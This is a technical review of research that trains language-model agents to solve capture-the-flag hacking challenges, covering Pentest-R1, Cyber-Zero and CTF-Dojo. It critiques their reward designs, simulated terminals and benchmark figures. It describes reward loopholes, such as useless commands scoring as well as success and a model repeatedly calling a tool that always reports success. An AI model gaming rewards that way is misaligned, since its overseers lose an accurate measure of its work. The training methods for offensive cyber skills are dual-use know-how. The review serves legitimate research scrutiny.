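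The later version adds a multiple-choice test from the *AICrypto* benchmark (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with 135 questions about cryptography, 118 of which have a single correct answer. Training raised the model's score from 4% to 19%. Guessing on the single-answer questions and getting all the others wrong would score about 17% with five options per question, or 22% with four. The trained model therefore did about as well as guessing, and the untrained model did far worse. A likely explanation is that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer, and that training fixed this without adding much knowledge of cryptography. Wang and colleagues report a score of 97.8% for o3.

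This fits the team's view that the gains came from more reliable use of Python. That skill is useful and could transfer to other tasks, but it is different from learning to break ciphers.

### Pentest-R1: expert walkthroughs, then live attempts

Kong and colleagues released Pentest-R1 in August 2025. Their model worked at a Linux shell, so it had to handle files, programs and error messages as well as puzzles. They started from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO in two stages.

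The first stage used more than 500 walkthroughs by experts who had broken into practice machines on the training platforms Hack The Box and VulnHub. The team extracted each command and its output. Since walkthroughs rarely record what the expert was thinking, another language model wrote a plausible thought to go before each command, and people proofread the results. This produced about 14,000 steps. At each step, the model being trained received the expert's path so far and had to write the next thought and command.

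The reward for a response c, compared with the expert's response c*, was

R(c, c*) = R_format(c) + R_accuracy(c, c*).

The format part of the reward gave 0.3 for a thinking section and 0.3 for the correct type of heading. The accuracy part gave 0.2 for the right step number and 1.0 for exactly the expert's command. A similar command received 0.7 × J if J, its Jaccard similarity to the expert's command, was above 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. If the elements are words, a five-word command that shares four words with a five-word expert command has J = 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and receives about 0.47.

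A perfect response therefore scored 1.8. One with the correct layout and the wrong command scored 0.8, the same proportion of the maximum that Random-Crypto's later version gives to a correctly formatted failure. If a different command would have worked just as well but shared too few words with the expert's, it received only the format points and the 0.2 for its step number. The next step continued from the expert's command regardless, so the model never received the results of its own command.

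It does see them in the second stage, online reinforcement learning in InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school challenges. The model made four attempts at each challenge, with up to eight turns per attempt, and the team went through the challenges twice. Choosing an easy set probably helped, since in Zhuo and colleagues' tests the related Qwen3-8B captured 42% of the flags in InterCode-CTF but almost none in NYU CTF Bench.

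An attempt's score was the sum of its rewards for each turn:

- +1.0 for capturing the flag;
- +0.1 for a command that worked, of which 0.05 was for being valid and 0.05 for running successfully;
- −0.1 for a malformed or failed command;
- −0.2 if the attempt ended with a wrong flag.

Kong and colleagues used a loss mask to apply GRPO's update only to the model's own text. The mask assigns 1 to tokens the model wrote and 0 to tokens of terminal output, and the loss counts only the tokens marked 1. CyAgent used the same technique.

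Pentest-R1's formula differs from *DeepSeekMath*'s in that it computes a single probability ratio for all the text the model wrote in an attempt, rather than one for each token. If each of 1,000 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the combined ratio would be about 2.7. If the software followed the formula as written, the clipping limit would therefore take effect after a much smaller change to the model than with per-token ratios.

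### Ten useless commands against one flag

Pentest-R1 gave a reward of 0.1 for each command that worked, even if it achieved nothing, such as listing the same directory again. Ten such commands would earn 1.0, the same as capturing the flag on the first turn. Attempts ended after eight turns, however, so useless commands could earn at most 0.8. With the same rewards and a 15-turn limit, an agent could earn 1.5 without getting any closer to the flag.

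Even with eight turns, some failures score higher than some successes:

| Attempt | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven working commands, then the flag | 0.7 + 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Flag on the first turn | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eight working commands, no flag | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three failed commands, then the flag | −0.3 + 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Seven working commands, then a wrong flag | 0.7 − 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose one attempt in a group of four captures the flag after three errors, and the other three attempts run eight harmless commands each. The mean score is 0.775, so the successful attempt scores below average, and training makes it less likely. This combination may be rare, but it discourages trying things that might fail and learning from the errors, which is an important part of hacking.

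The rewards also encourage delay. An agent that knows the flag by turn three earns 0.1 for each harmless command it runs before submitting. An efficiency bonus, which researchers tried in the 2026 work on privilege escalation, encourages the agent to submit sooner.

A case outside hacking shows that such incentives can ruin a training run. *Learning to Present* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to make presentation slides with tools. One tool, which reviewed the slides without changing them, always reported success, while the more productive tools could fail and bring negative rewards. In the longer of two runs, the model ended up calling the review tool over and over. The paper recommends penalizing calls to such tools or reducing the reward with each use.

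Kong and colleagues report no such collapse. The trained agent also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the original model (1.64 million compared with 2.39 million), which suggests that it did not learn to waste time. This evidence is indirect, because an agent can also save tokens by giving up early or submitting a wrong flag. Training may also have been too short for the model to discover the weakness. Even if the team used all 100 InterCode-CTF challenges, two passes with four attempts each come to only 800 attempts.

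Rewarding steps is still useful when all attempts would otherwise receive the same reward. In *CIGPO (2026)*, which trained agents to search for and read evidence, every attempt in an ordinary GRPO run eventually broke the format rules and received the same penalty of −2.0. All the advantages were then 0, and the model could not recover. Rewards for useful intermediate turns restored some variation between attempts. Li's 350 zeros present the same problem, since those rewards were also identical.

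The alternative is to reward only the final result and choose tasks that the model can sometimes solve. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions about images. An answer that the software cannot read earns 0, so the method needs no separate format reward. The training program keeps adjusting which questions it selects. Muzsai and colleagues used only easy challenges, which was a simpler, fixed version of this idea.

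Sparse rewards may not work as well for capturing flags as they do in other parts of security. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that they work well for training defenders in simulated networks, but attributes this partly to defenders starting with an uncompromised network, which is already the goal or close to it. An attacker starts far from the flag and may never reach it by trial and error.

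### What the two stages of Pentest-R1 gained

Unlike Random-Crypto's main test, Pentest-R1's used benchmarks that were separate from its training environment. The agent got three attempts at each task, with 15 turns per attempt on Cybench and 30 on AutoPenBench. It solved 24.2% of AutoPenBench and 15.0% of Cybench, or 8 of 33 tasks and 6 of 40. Kong and colleagues also tested versions of the model with parts of the training left out:

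| Training | AutoPenBench (of 33) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only (GRPO on the walkthroughs) | 3 | 5 |
| Second stage only (live attempts) | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

The clearest gain was on AutoPenBench, where the model trained with both stages solved seven more tasks than the original model and five more than a model trained with either stage alone. On Cybench, adding live training to the walkthroughs led to only one more solved task, which could be chance. The share of AutoPenBench subtasks the agent completed rose only slightly, from 29.7% to 33.4%. The trained model seems to have improved more at finishing attacks than at making partial progress.

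Training the model to imitate the walkthroughs did not improve its results, while training it with GRPO on the same material helped it solve two more tasks on each benchmark. With GRPO, the model wrote four responses at each step and learned from the differences between their scores. This may be a better way to use the data than imitation, but the gain is small and each version was apparently trained only once.

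Some of the practice material may also have resembled the test. The walkthroughs came partly from Hack The Box, and the sample attempt in Li's report shows that at least one Cybench challenge uses that company's flag format. Large overlaps are unlikely because practice machines and competition challenges are different products, but Kong and colleagues don't describe checking for them.

The comparisons with other models need more caution. Kong and colleagues say their model matched the best proprietary models on Cybench, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved 6 of the 40 tasks in their tests. Zhuo and colleagues used a different scaffold with 40 turns and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 30% in single attempts, or 12 tasks. A Princeton leaderboard lists 25% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 20% for both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

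Pentest-R1's comparison table lists o1-preview at 10%. That figure and o1-preview's subtask score match the single-attempt results that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, so the table appears to compare three attempts by Pentest-R1 with one attempt by some of its competitors. On AutoPenBench, Pentest-R1 solved eight tasks, one more than GPT-4o and one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Neither score is competitive now. By May 2026, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task on the first attempt. Pentest-R1's improvement over the model it started from is the more lasting result. It shows that a team with two graphics processors could make a small open model better at using a shell by combining expert walkthroughs with a short period of live practice.

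## Cyber-Zero: training on simulated runs without any environment, August 2025

Cyber-Zero fine-tunes models on synthetic trajectories selected by rejection sampling, without online reinforcement learning. Zhuo and colleagues had one language model play a CTF competitor and another play the competitor's terminal, so none of the commands in the training data ever ran on a computer. They kept the runs that ended with the right flag and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Cyber-Zero needs containers only for testing. Pentest-R1, released the same month, also began with written solutions but needed live containers for its second stage.

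### Two models and a writeup

Cyber-Zero's simulated runs were based on writeups, participants' published accounts of how they solved a challenge. Thousands are available on CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. Zhuo and colleagues discarded writeups shorter than 1,000 characters and any from competitions used in their test benchmarks. Many of the rest lacked the challenge's description or its list of files, so the team had DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large open model, fill in what was missing and extract the flag. They ended up with 6,188 writeups of 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions.

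DeepSeek-V3-0324 then played both roles. As the player, it received the task description and the list of files, but not the writeup or the flag, and wrote some reasoning and one command per turn. As the terminal, it received the writeup and the flag, and wrote what a Linux machine would print in reply. If the player kept making mistakes, the terminal could add a brief hint, such as a suggestion to look at a file again. The team found that the player struggled to reach flags without these hints.

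The prompts made the runs longer and messier than a writeup. The player had to make mistakes on purpose, pretend not to know the task and take at least ten steps. The terminal had to make some files too long to read at once and keep the flag hard to find. The published player prompt contains the phrase "using only the metadata and the writeup as guidance", which conflicts with the paper's account that the player never received the writeup. The phrase may be left over from an earlier design.

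The team generated three runs of up to 40 turns for each writeup, or about 18,600 in all. A run had to pass four checks:

- The submitted flag matched the one from the writeup exactly.
- The player's responses followed the scaffold's format, with a single command in each.
- The terminal's output had the right layout and looked realistic.
- A language model judged the run to be consistent with the writeup.

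The team also dropped runs longer than 32,768 tokens to save computing power. About half of the runs, 9,464, remained for training.

### What a simulated terminal can get wrong

In a real container, an agent normally needs a working solution to read the flag. Cyber-Zero instead puts the flag in the prompt of the language model that simulates the terminal. The model can print the flag as the output of a script that would have crashed if it were run, and the run still passes the flag check. The prompt tells the model not to give the flag away and to check the player's scripts for errors, but the model can only guess what a script would do.

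One cryptography run, which Zhuo and colleagues used for training and print in full, shows how wrong the guesses can be. The challenge defines an unusual rule for multiplying pairs of numbers. The player suspects that the rule is the same as multiplication in a standard number system and writes a script to compare the two. The simulated terminal prints identical results for both, and the player concludes that the rules match exactly.

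Under the challenge's rule, (1, 1) multiplied by itself gives (13338, 4), but the system in the player's script gives (13338, 2). A real computer would almost certainly have printed two different results, which would have led the player to look for the mistake. The paper's commentary nevertheless describes the test as confirming the player's idea.

The same run contains simpler errors, yet it passed all four checks. The script prints p² − 1 for a number p that ends in 3. The result must end in 8, because p² ends in 9, but the terminal's output ends in 6. The terminal also lists a file as 785 bytes long and then displays much more text than that. At one point the player writes "You're right" to a terminal that has printed only its usual prompt.

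*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make such errors. Seven models were given the full state of a simulated system, a command and the program code behind it, and had to produce both the visible output and the resulting changes to the system. When the command changed nothing, all seven almost always got the state right, but their output matched the real output exactly in only 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. When a command changed three to six things, DeepSeek-V3.2, a later relative of Cyber-Zero's terminal model, gave exactly the right output in 76.5% of cases but the right new state in only 8.5%. The output can therefore look correct when the simulated state is wrong, and neither the agent nor a format check would detect the error.

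Those tests used business-style tools rather than terminals, and the scoring was strict. Some correct answers depended on details, such as clock times, that a model may have had no way to know. In another respect, the tests were easier than Cyber-Zero's task, because Cyber-Zero's terminal model had to work out the current state from the conversation so far. *EnvSimBench* isolates this problem and calls it state drift, in which earlier changes, such as an edit to a file, silently disappear.

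Wrong output from the simulated terminal probably does less harm in imitation learning than it would in reinforcement learning. A model that imitates the player can still learn useful habits, such as inspecting the files first and reading error messages, from a run with bad arithmetic. A model trained by reinforcement in the same terminal would be rewarded for anything that made the terminal print the flag, so it could learn to write scripts that only look convincing. Researchers have used simulated environments for both kinds of training, for example in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025).

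One remedy is to tie the simulation to something real. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) generates synthetic records of software development. It allows some noise in the invented steps, but every record ends in a real code repository. Cyber-Zero is tied less closely to reality, because the writeup describes an attack that once worked but does not show what each command printed.

Another remedy is to train the simulator itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, used more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments, including terminals, to train models that predict what an environment will return. Researchers can also instruct the simulator to introduce specific problems, such as a disk that fills up during an installation. In the team's experiments, reinforcement learning with this simulator improved agents more than training in real environments alone.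 The gains were on general tool-use and search tasks, so they do not show that the method works for hacking, where success often depends on the exact behaviour of a faulty program.

### EnIGMA+ and the repaired benchmarks

The simulated runs copy the interface of EnIGMA, the scaffold with interactive debugging and server tools, so the trained models could work in it without conversion. Zhuo and colleagues tested the models in EnIGMA+, their own version of the scaffold, which can run challenges in parallel because each container has its own network interface. EnIGMA+ also summarises long output in a simpler way, because the text recovered from a compiled program could be too long for some models to read.

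The team also checked the 340 tasks in the three test benchmarks and found faults in 20, or 6%. They repaired three and excluded 17:

| Benchmark | Repaired | Excluded | Reasons for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 0 | 9 | Seven relied on servers that no longer worked; two required the agent to read images |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 | 8 | Seven lacked container settings; one lacked files |
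| Cybench | 1 | 0 | – |

The Cybench fault was a wrong server name that someone introduced when redistributing the benchmark, so the original is unaffected. An agent can't solve a task whose server does not respond, so faults like these lower every model's score. Zhuo and colleagues released the repaired benchmarks along with EnIGMA+ and the code for generating runs. The code stops a run after 30 turns by default, but the paper uses 40, so anyone repeating the work has to change that setting.

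### Gains by model

Every model the team fine-tuned solved more challenges afterwards. The table shows task counts calculated from the percentages Zhuo and colleagues report for single attempts at the 323 usable tasks. SWE-agent-LM is a pair of models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs.

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 75 | 32 |
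| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 94 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 108 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 54 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 83 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 41 | 85 | 44 |

After training, larger models outperformed smaller ones in each family, but they did not always improve more. Qwen2.5-32B was the best model before training and improved the least.

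SWE-agent-LM-7B solved nothing before fine-tuning because it failed to follow basic instructions. Its score mainly reflects an inability to work in this scaffold, though Zhuo and colleagues take the weak results of both SWE-agent-LM models as evidence that skill at repairing software does not carry over to security. After fine-tuning it solved 54 tasks, as many as Qwen2.5-7B, so much of its gain probably came from learning to follow the format. The other models may have benefited in the same way, since the training runs and the tests used nearly the same interface. A test in an unfamiliar scaffold would show how much of the improvement is hacking skill.

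The best model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. This average pools all 323 tasks, so each benchmark counts in proportion to its size:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 9 | 26 | 12 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| All | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 98 (30.3%) |

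Of the 37 additional flags, 15 came from high-school challenges and 17 from the university-level set, where the model still failed 166 of 192 tasks. The other five more than tripled the model's score on Cybench, but five is a small number.

The current version of the paper gives the largest gain as 11.4 points, while an earlier version and the abstract that Zhuo and colleagues published with the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 both give 13.1. The score after training is the same, but the baseline is 22.0% in the current version and 20.3% in the earlier one. The difference appears to come from the nine excluded InterCode-CTF tasks. The earlier version lists the untrained model's score on that benchmark as 60.0%, which is 60 solved tasks divided by the original 100 rather than the 91 that the team used. Dividing by 91 gives 65.9% and raises the overall baseline to 22.0%. The same correction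 accounts for the change in Qwen3-14B's baseline from 18.6% to 20.1%.

Zhuo and colleagues describe their best model as comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 37.2% of the tasks, 12 tasks more than their model. But the runs in which their model captured a flag cost only $0.59 in total, compared with $22.16 for Claude's. These totals exclude failed runs, which were the majority for both models.

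### How the student beat its teacher

After training on DeepSeek-V3-0324's runs, Qwen3-32B solved ten more tasks than that model, despite having about a twentieth as many parameters. The paper does not explain why. The lead comes entirely from NYU CTF Bench. The two models tied on InterCode-CTF, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved more tasks on Cybench. With each benchmark weighted equally, DeepSeek-V3-0324 is slightly ahead, averaging 38.7% against 37.8%.

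The most likely reason the student did so well is that it learned from more than the teacher's unaided ability. The terminal model had the human solution and could give the player hints, so some of the competitors' knowledge passed into the runs. Filtering also removed the failures, so the student imitated only the teacher's successful runs. The student may also have benefited from practising in EnIGMA's format, whereas the teacher had to use the scaffold from its instructions alone. Chance may have contributed too, since each model made only one attempt per task.

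Overlap between training and test material is harder to assess. The team excluded the competitions in the benchmarks, but organisers often reuse ideas, so the model may learn the trick behind a benchmark challenge from a writeup of another event. That would still be useful learning, but the benchmark results would be weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

### Which parts of the data mattered

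The most informative experiment compared the two-model method with a cheaper one, in which a single model wrote the whole run in one pass, including the terminal's replies. Zhuo and colleagues report results that correspond to these task counts:

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 65 |
| Runs written in one pass | 23 | 38 |
| Runs written by two models in turn | 75 | 94 |

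Training on the one-pass runs left both models much worse than before. The likely cause is distribution shift. These runs were short and direct and contained few errors, so the models had seen few failed commands in training, and when a command failed they often repeated it. On InterCode-CTF, Qwen3-8B repeated an action three times in a row in 36% of its runs before training, 74% after training on one-pass runs and 11% after two-model runs.

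The larger models also scored higher and looped less often. For Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with such a loop fell from 17.4% to 7.4% across the three benchmarks. This drop may partly explain the higher scores, because an agent that repeats itself wastes its limited turns. The experiment does not show which feature of the two-model runs helped. They contained deliberate mistakes, but they were also longer, and only their player could receive hints from a separate terminal.

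More data also helped. Qwen3-14B scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF when trained on runs from only 10% of the challenges, slightly below its 60.4% without training, and 73.6% when trained on runs from all of them. Training on three runs per writeup instead of one raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9% (from 11 tasks to 19). Zhuo and colleagues credit the variety of challenges and solutions. But every model went through its data twice, so larger datasets also meant more training updates. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

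The fine-tuned 8B and 14B models still solved more tasks than the originals when both had up to five attempts at each, and Cyber-Zero reports that the gap widened with more attempts. This suggests some new ability and not only greater reliability, although five attempts are too few to be sure.

Zhuo and colleagues also released CTF-Dojo in August 2025. It replaced the simulated terminal with real containers, so they could train on runs whose commands had actually worked.

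### The authors on misuse

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to find vulnerabilities for defenders could also find them for attackers, or help build malicious tools. They write that removing the need for real environments "further amplifies this concern" because it makes such training accessible to more people. Anyone with access to a capable model and public writeups could produce the training data without rebuilding any vulnerable servers. They still argue for open research, with "appropriate safeguards" and cooperation between researchers, model developers and safety institutions, but their statement does not specify any safeguards. The code's licence forbids commercial use, but this is unlikely to deter attackers.

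## CTF-Dojo: training on verified runs in real containers, August 2025

CTF-Dojo, which Zhuo and colleagues released in the same month as Cyber-Zero, is a set of 658 working CTF challenges for training language-model agents. The terminal output in its training runs came from real containers, whereas a language model simulated the output in Cyber-Zero's. The training method is again rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with two large models as teachers. The project used no online reinforcement learning.

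### From a teaching archive to containers for agents

The challenges come from the CTF Archive on pwn.college, a platform for learning computer security. In *CTF Archive*, Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 650 challenges from over a decade of competitions and getting them running again. Their work had already solved much of the problem that kept earlier researchers from building a training set.

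The archive's challenges were set up for students working in a browser on the platform's own machines. An agent needs a machine to work on, a separate target to attack and a task description without notes for maintainers. Zhuo and colleagues wrote CTF-Forge, an automated pipeline that converts the challenges into this form.

CTF-Forge first determines whether a challenge needs a server. A vulnerable program that participants attack over a network needs one, but an encrypted message does not. For a server challenge, a language model receives the challenge's files, category and description, along with the archive's notes on running it. The model writes the container's configuration, which lists the operating system, the libraries, the files to copy and the network port. It also writes a file that gives the target a network address, and another with the task description that the agent will see.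 CTF-Forge then builds the container and checks that the service responds.

The prompts include practical advice, such as that many vulnerable programs exit immediately when started directly because they expect a network connection, not because they are broken. The prompts also require programs to send their output immediately, since an agent could otherwise wait for a reply that is still in a buffer. The model must leave the archive's flag-checking files out of the container.

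If a challenge's flag is hidden in a file that every participant receives, the flag has to stay as the organisers set it. The archive can store a hash of such a flag, a value that is easy to compute from the flag but hard to reverse. If the flag is on a server, CTF-Forge can generate a new one, which no model can have memorised. Every user on the target machine has permission to read the flag file, so the agent must be kept outside that machine and have to make the vulnerable program reveal the file.

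The conversion takes minutes per challenge. Zhuo and colleagues report a consistency rate of 98% and count 650 of the 658 environments as stable and reproducible. The archive's standard format helped, and they expect more varied collections to need better methods, such as agents that work out which software is missing. The archive has since grown, and pwn.college now lists 861 challenges.

A challenge can be impossible to solve even if its container builds and responds. The two teacher models never solved 384 of CTF-Dojo's challenges, and without solvers like Cybench's, it is hard to tell whether each of these is difficult or broken.

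### Correct flags that the checker rejected

In four challenges the checker was wrong. Zhuo and colleagues noticed because agents kept submitting the same flag and the checker kept rejecting it. One of these challenges, from a 2014 competition, was a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number. Here the number was 2449, which is 31 × 79. The agent factored it, calculated the private key and decrypted the message into a readable flag. The team found a blog post about a similar challenge that confirmed the agent's answer, so the archive had stored the wrong hash.

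In rejection sampling, an error like this removes only a few training examples. It could do more damage in online reinforcement learning. If the reward penalized wrong flags, as Pentest-R1's does, an attempt that solved the challenge would score lower than an otherwise identical one that submitted nothing, and training would discourage the correct answer.

### How thousands of attempts became 486 examples

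The two teachers were Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, both large open models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more of the challenges than either, but the team avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on training other models with their output. The teachers worked in EnIGMA+, with up to 40 turns per attempt.

Together, the teachers made twelve attempts per challenge. If every challenge received all twelve, they made about 7,900 attempts, and roughly one in eight captured the flag. The 1,006 successful runs covered 274 challenges. Most took between 5 and 15 turns, though some reached the turn limit.

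The team then removed duplicates and kept at most two runs per challenge, so that challenges the teachers solved every time would not dominate the data. This left 486 runs. If all 274 challenges are still represented, 212 contributed two runs each and 62 contributed one.

A run qualified for training if the agent captured the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* objects that nobody examined how the agent did so.

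Selecting successes also changed the mix of skills in the data. The category sizes below follow from the solve rates that Zhuo and colleagues report:

| Category | Challenges | Solved by at least one teacher | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 | 62% |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 | 12% |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 | 42% |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 | 42% |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 | 45% |
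| Web exploitation | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| All | 658 | 274 | 42% |

Binary exploitation makes up a quarter of the containers but only 7% of the challenges with a successful run, more than half of which are cryptography. The smaller models therefore got the fewest examples per container in the category where their teachers were weakest. Adding more binary-exploitation containers would help little unless the teachers could solve them.

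### Writeups as hints

To get more successful runs, CTF-Dojo gave the teacher models redacted writeups. The agent read a writeup before starting, but it still had to find commands that worked in the container. Without redaction, an agent could copy the flag in challenges where the flag is fixed. In Cyber-Zero, only the simulated terminal had access to the human solution.

Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 writeups from CTFtime but could match only 252 of them to the archive's challenges, covering 150 of its 658 challenges. They then compared six models with and without these writeups as hints. With hints, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. Qwen3-Coder improved from about 157 to 214, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 only from about 200 to 223.

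If the hints caused the whole average gain of 49 solved challenges, they turned failure into success on about a third of the 150 challenges that had a writeup. That is a large effect, and matching more writeups could increase it. Binary exploitation, the hardest category, remained difficult with hints. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 21% of those challenges, up from 15% without hints.

The experiment measures how many training runs the hints produce, but not how useful those runs are. A teacher that has read the solution may go straight to the right weakness, and its run may not show how to find that weakness without the solution. A student trained on such a run learns to make the same move without the information behind it. Training one student on hinted runs and another on the same number of unhinted runs would show whether hints make the runs less useful.

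### Randomised environments

The team also varied the containers between attempts. They changed port numbers, moved files to different paths, added irrelevant code and generated new flags. With four attempts per challenge, both teachers solved more challenges in the varied containers than in fixed ones:

| Teacher | Fixed containers | Randomised containers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 169 | 211 | 25% |
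| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 156 | 217 | 39% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that variety prevents "brittle overfitting to environment artifacts". That is a good reason to randomise a training environment, but it can't easily explain these numbers, because the teachers were not learning between attempts and so could not overfit. Irrelevant code and unfamiliar paths should, if anything, make a challenge harder, and changing the flag means a teacher can't succeed by recalling the old one.

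A more likely explanation is that small changes in what the agent sees lead it to try different approaches. Four attempts in slightly different containers would then be more likely to include a success than four in identical ones, which may all repeat the same mistake. The gap also widened with the number of attempts, as expected if this explanation is right. Faults in some of the non-randomised containers could also have contributed. Either way, randomisation produces more training data for little extra effort, though the experiment doesn't show that students trained on that data do better in unfamiliar environments.

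### Two teachers or one

The teachers solved similar numbers of challenges, but not the same ones. Both solved 181, only Qwen3-Coder solved another 44, and only DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved a further 49. Zhuo and colleagues trained students on each teacher's runs separately and on both together. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of solved test tasks, out of 323:

| Training runs from | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
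|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 56 | 77 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 57 | 80 | 101 |
| Both | 61 | 83 | 103 |

Models trained on runs from both Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved two to four more tasks than those trained on DeepSeek-V3-0324's runs alone. This gain was small but consistent across model sizes. The combined set also covered more challenges, so the gain may come from more data rather than from the variety of teachers.

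More surprisingly, Qwen3-32B solved 95 of the test tasks after training only on runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model that solved 79 itself. Cyber-Zero's best student also beat its teacher, and the likely reasons are the same, except that in CTF-Dojo the human knowledge came from writeups given to the teacher rather than from a simulated terminal's hints.

### Results by model size

Zhuo and colleagues tested the students on the same three benchmarks as Cyber-Zero. The table gives the number of solved tasks, with the untrained scores from the corrected version of the Cyber-Zero paper:

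| Model | Before | After | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43 (13.3%) | 61 (18.9%) | 38 → 49 | 3 → 8 | 2 → 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 (20.1%) | 83 (25.7%) | 55 → 65 | 5 → 11 | 5 → 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 (22.0%) | 103 (31.9%) | 60 → 76 | 9 → 20 | 2 → 7 |

After training, the largest model solved 32 more tasks, and the two smaller models each solved 18 more. Half of the largest model's gain came from the high-school challenges. On NYU CTF Bench, it more than doubled its score but still failed nine out of ten tasks.

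It is unclear how the team calculated these scores. They call the measure Pass@1 but report sampling three attempts per task. Averaging over three attempts would often give a fractional number of solved tasks, yet all nine benchmark scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks. If the team counted a task as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, the scores would be Pass@3 and would make the trained models look better than they are when compared with models given a single attempt.

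More training data helped models of every size. For Qwen3-32B, Zhuo and colleagues describe the rise from 22.0% with no runs to 31.9% with all 486 as nearly linear. That rate can't continue for long, since it would reach 100% at about 3,800 runs. But the gains showed no sign of levelling off within the range they tested, so a larger archive or better teachers would probably have improved the results further.

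Newer general-purpose models have passed these scores. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model of similar total size, scored 19.7% on NYU CTF Bench in a different scaffold, compared with 10.4% for CTF-Dojo's best student. Two models that other developers had built by further training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4.8% and 23.4%, so additional training can also remove much of this skill.

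### Why the gain is sometimes 11.6 points

The abstract of the current version of the CTF-Dojo paper, from November 2026, reports a largest improvement of 9.9 percentage points. The abstract that Zhuo and colleagues published with the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 reports 11.6 points, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* repeats that figure. All three describe the same trained model, which scored 31.9%.

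The difference comes from the same baseline error that led to the revision of Cyber-Zero's results. Correcting it raises the untrained Qwen3-32B's score from 20.3% to 22.0%, which lowers the gain from 11.6 points to 9.9.

The revision is incomplete. The paper's main results table still lists the 20.3% baseline and the 11.6-point gain, and the conclusion repeats that gain. The discussion of training data, however, uses a baseline of 22.0%. For Qwen3-14B, the same correction lowers the gain from 7.1 points to 5.6.

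### Real runs against simulated runs

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero used the same Qwen3 models, scaffold and benchmarks, but CTF-Dojo had about a twentieth as many training runs:

| Model | Untrained | CTF-Dojo, 486 real runs | Cyber-Zero, 9,464 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 61 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 103 | 108 |

With the 32B model, CTF-Dojo achieved 86% of Cyber-Zero's gain. The two trained models tied on Cybench, and the CTF-Dojo model solved one more task on InterCode-CTF, so Cyber-Zero's lead came entirely from NYU CTF Bench. With the smaller models, CTF-Dojo achieved only about 60% of the gain, and Cyber-Zero's extra simulated data clearly helped. Zhuo and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which fits the largest model best.

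These results show that a few hundred real runs can be enough for a large improvement, but not that real execution made each run more valuable, because Cyber-Zero's additional runs may have brought diminishing returns. Fine-tuning on relatively few examples can teach a model to use a scaffold and keep going after an error. If that accounts for much of the gain, a small set of simulated runs might have come close to CTF-Dojo's score.

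One Cyber-Zero experiment provides some evidence against this. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on runs from only a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, which would be roughly 950 runs, it solved 53 InterCode-CTF tasks, two fewer than before training. Trained on half as many real runs, it solved 65. This is the closest available comparison in amount of data, and it favours real execution.

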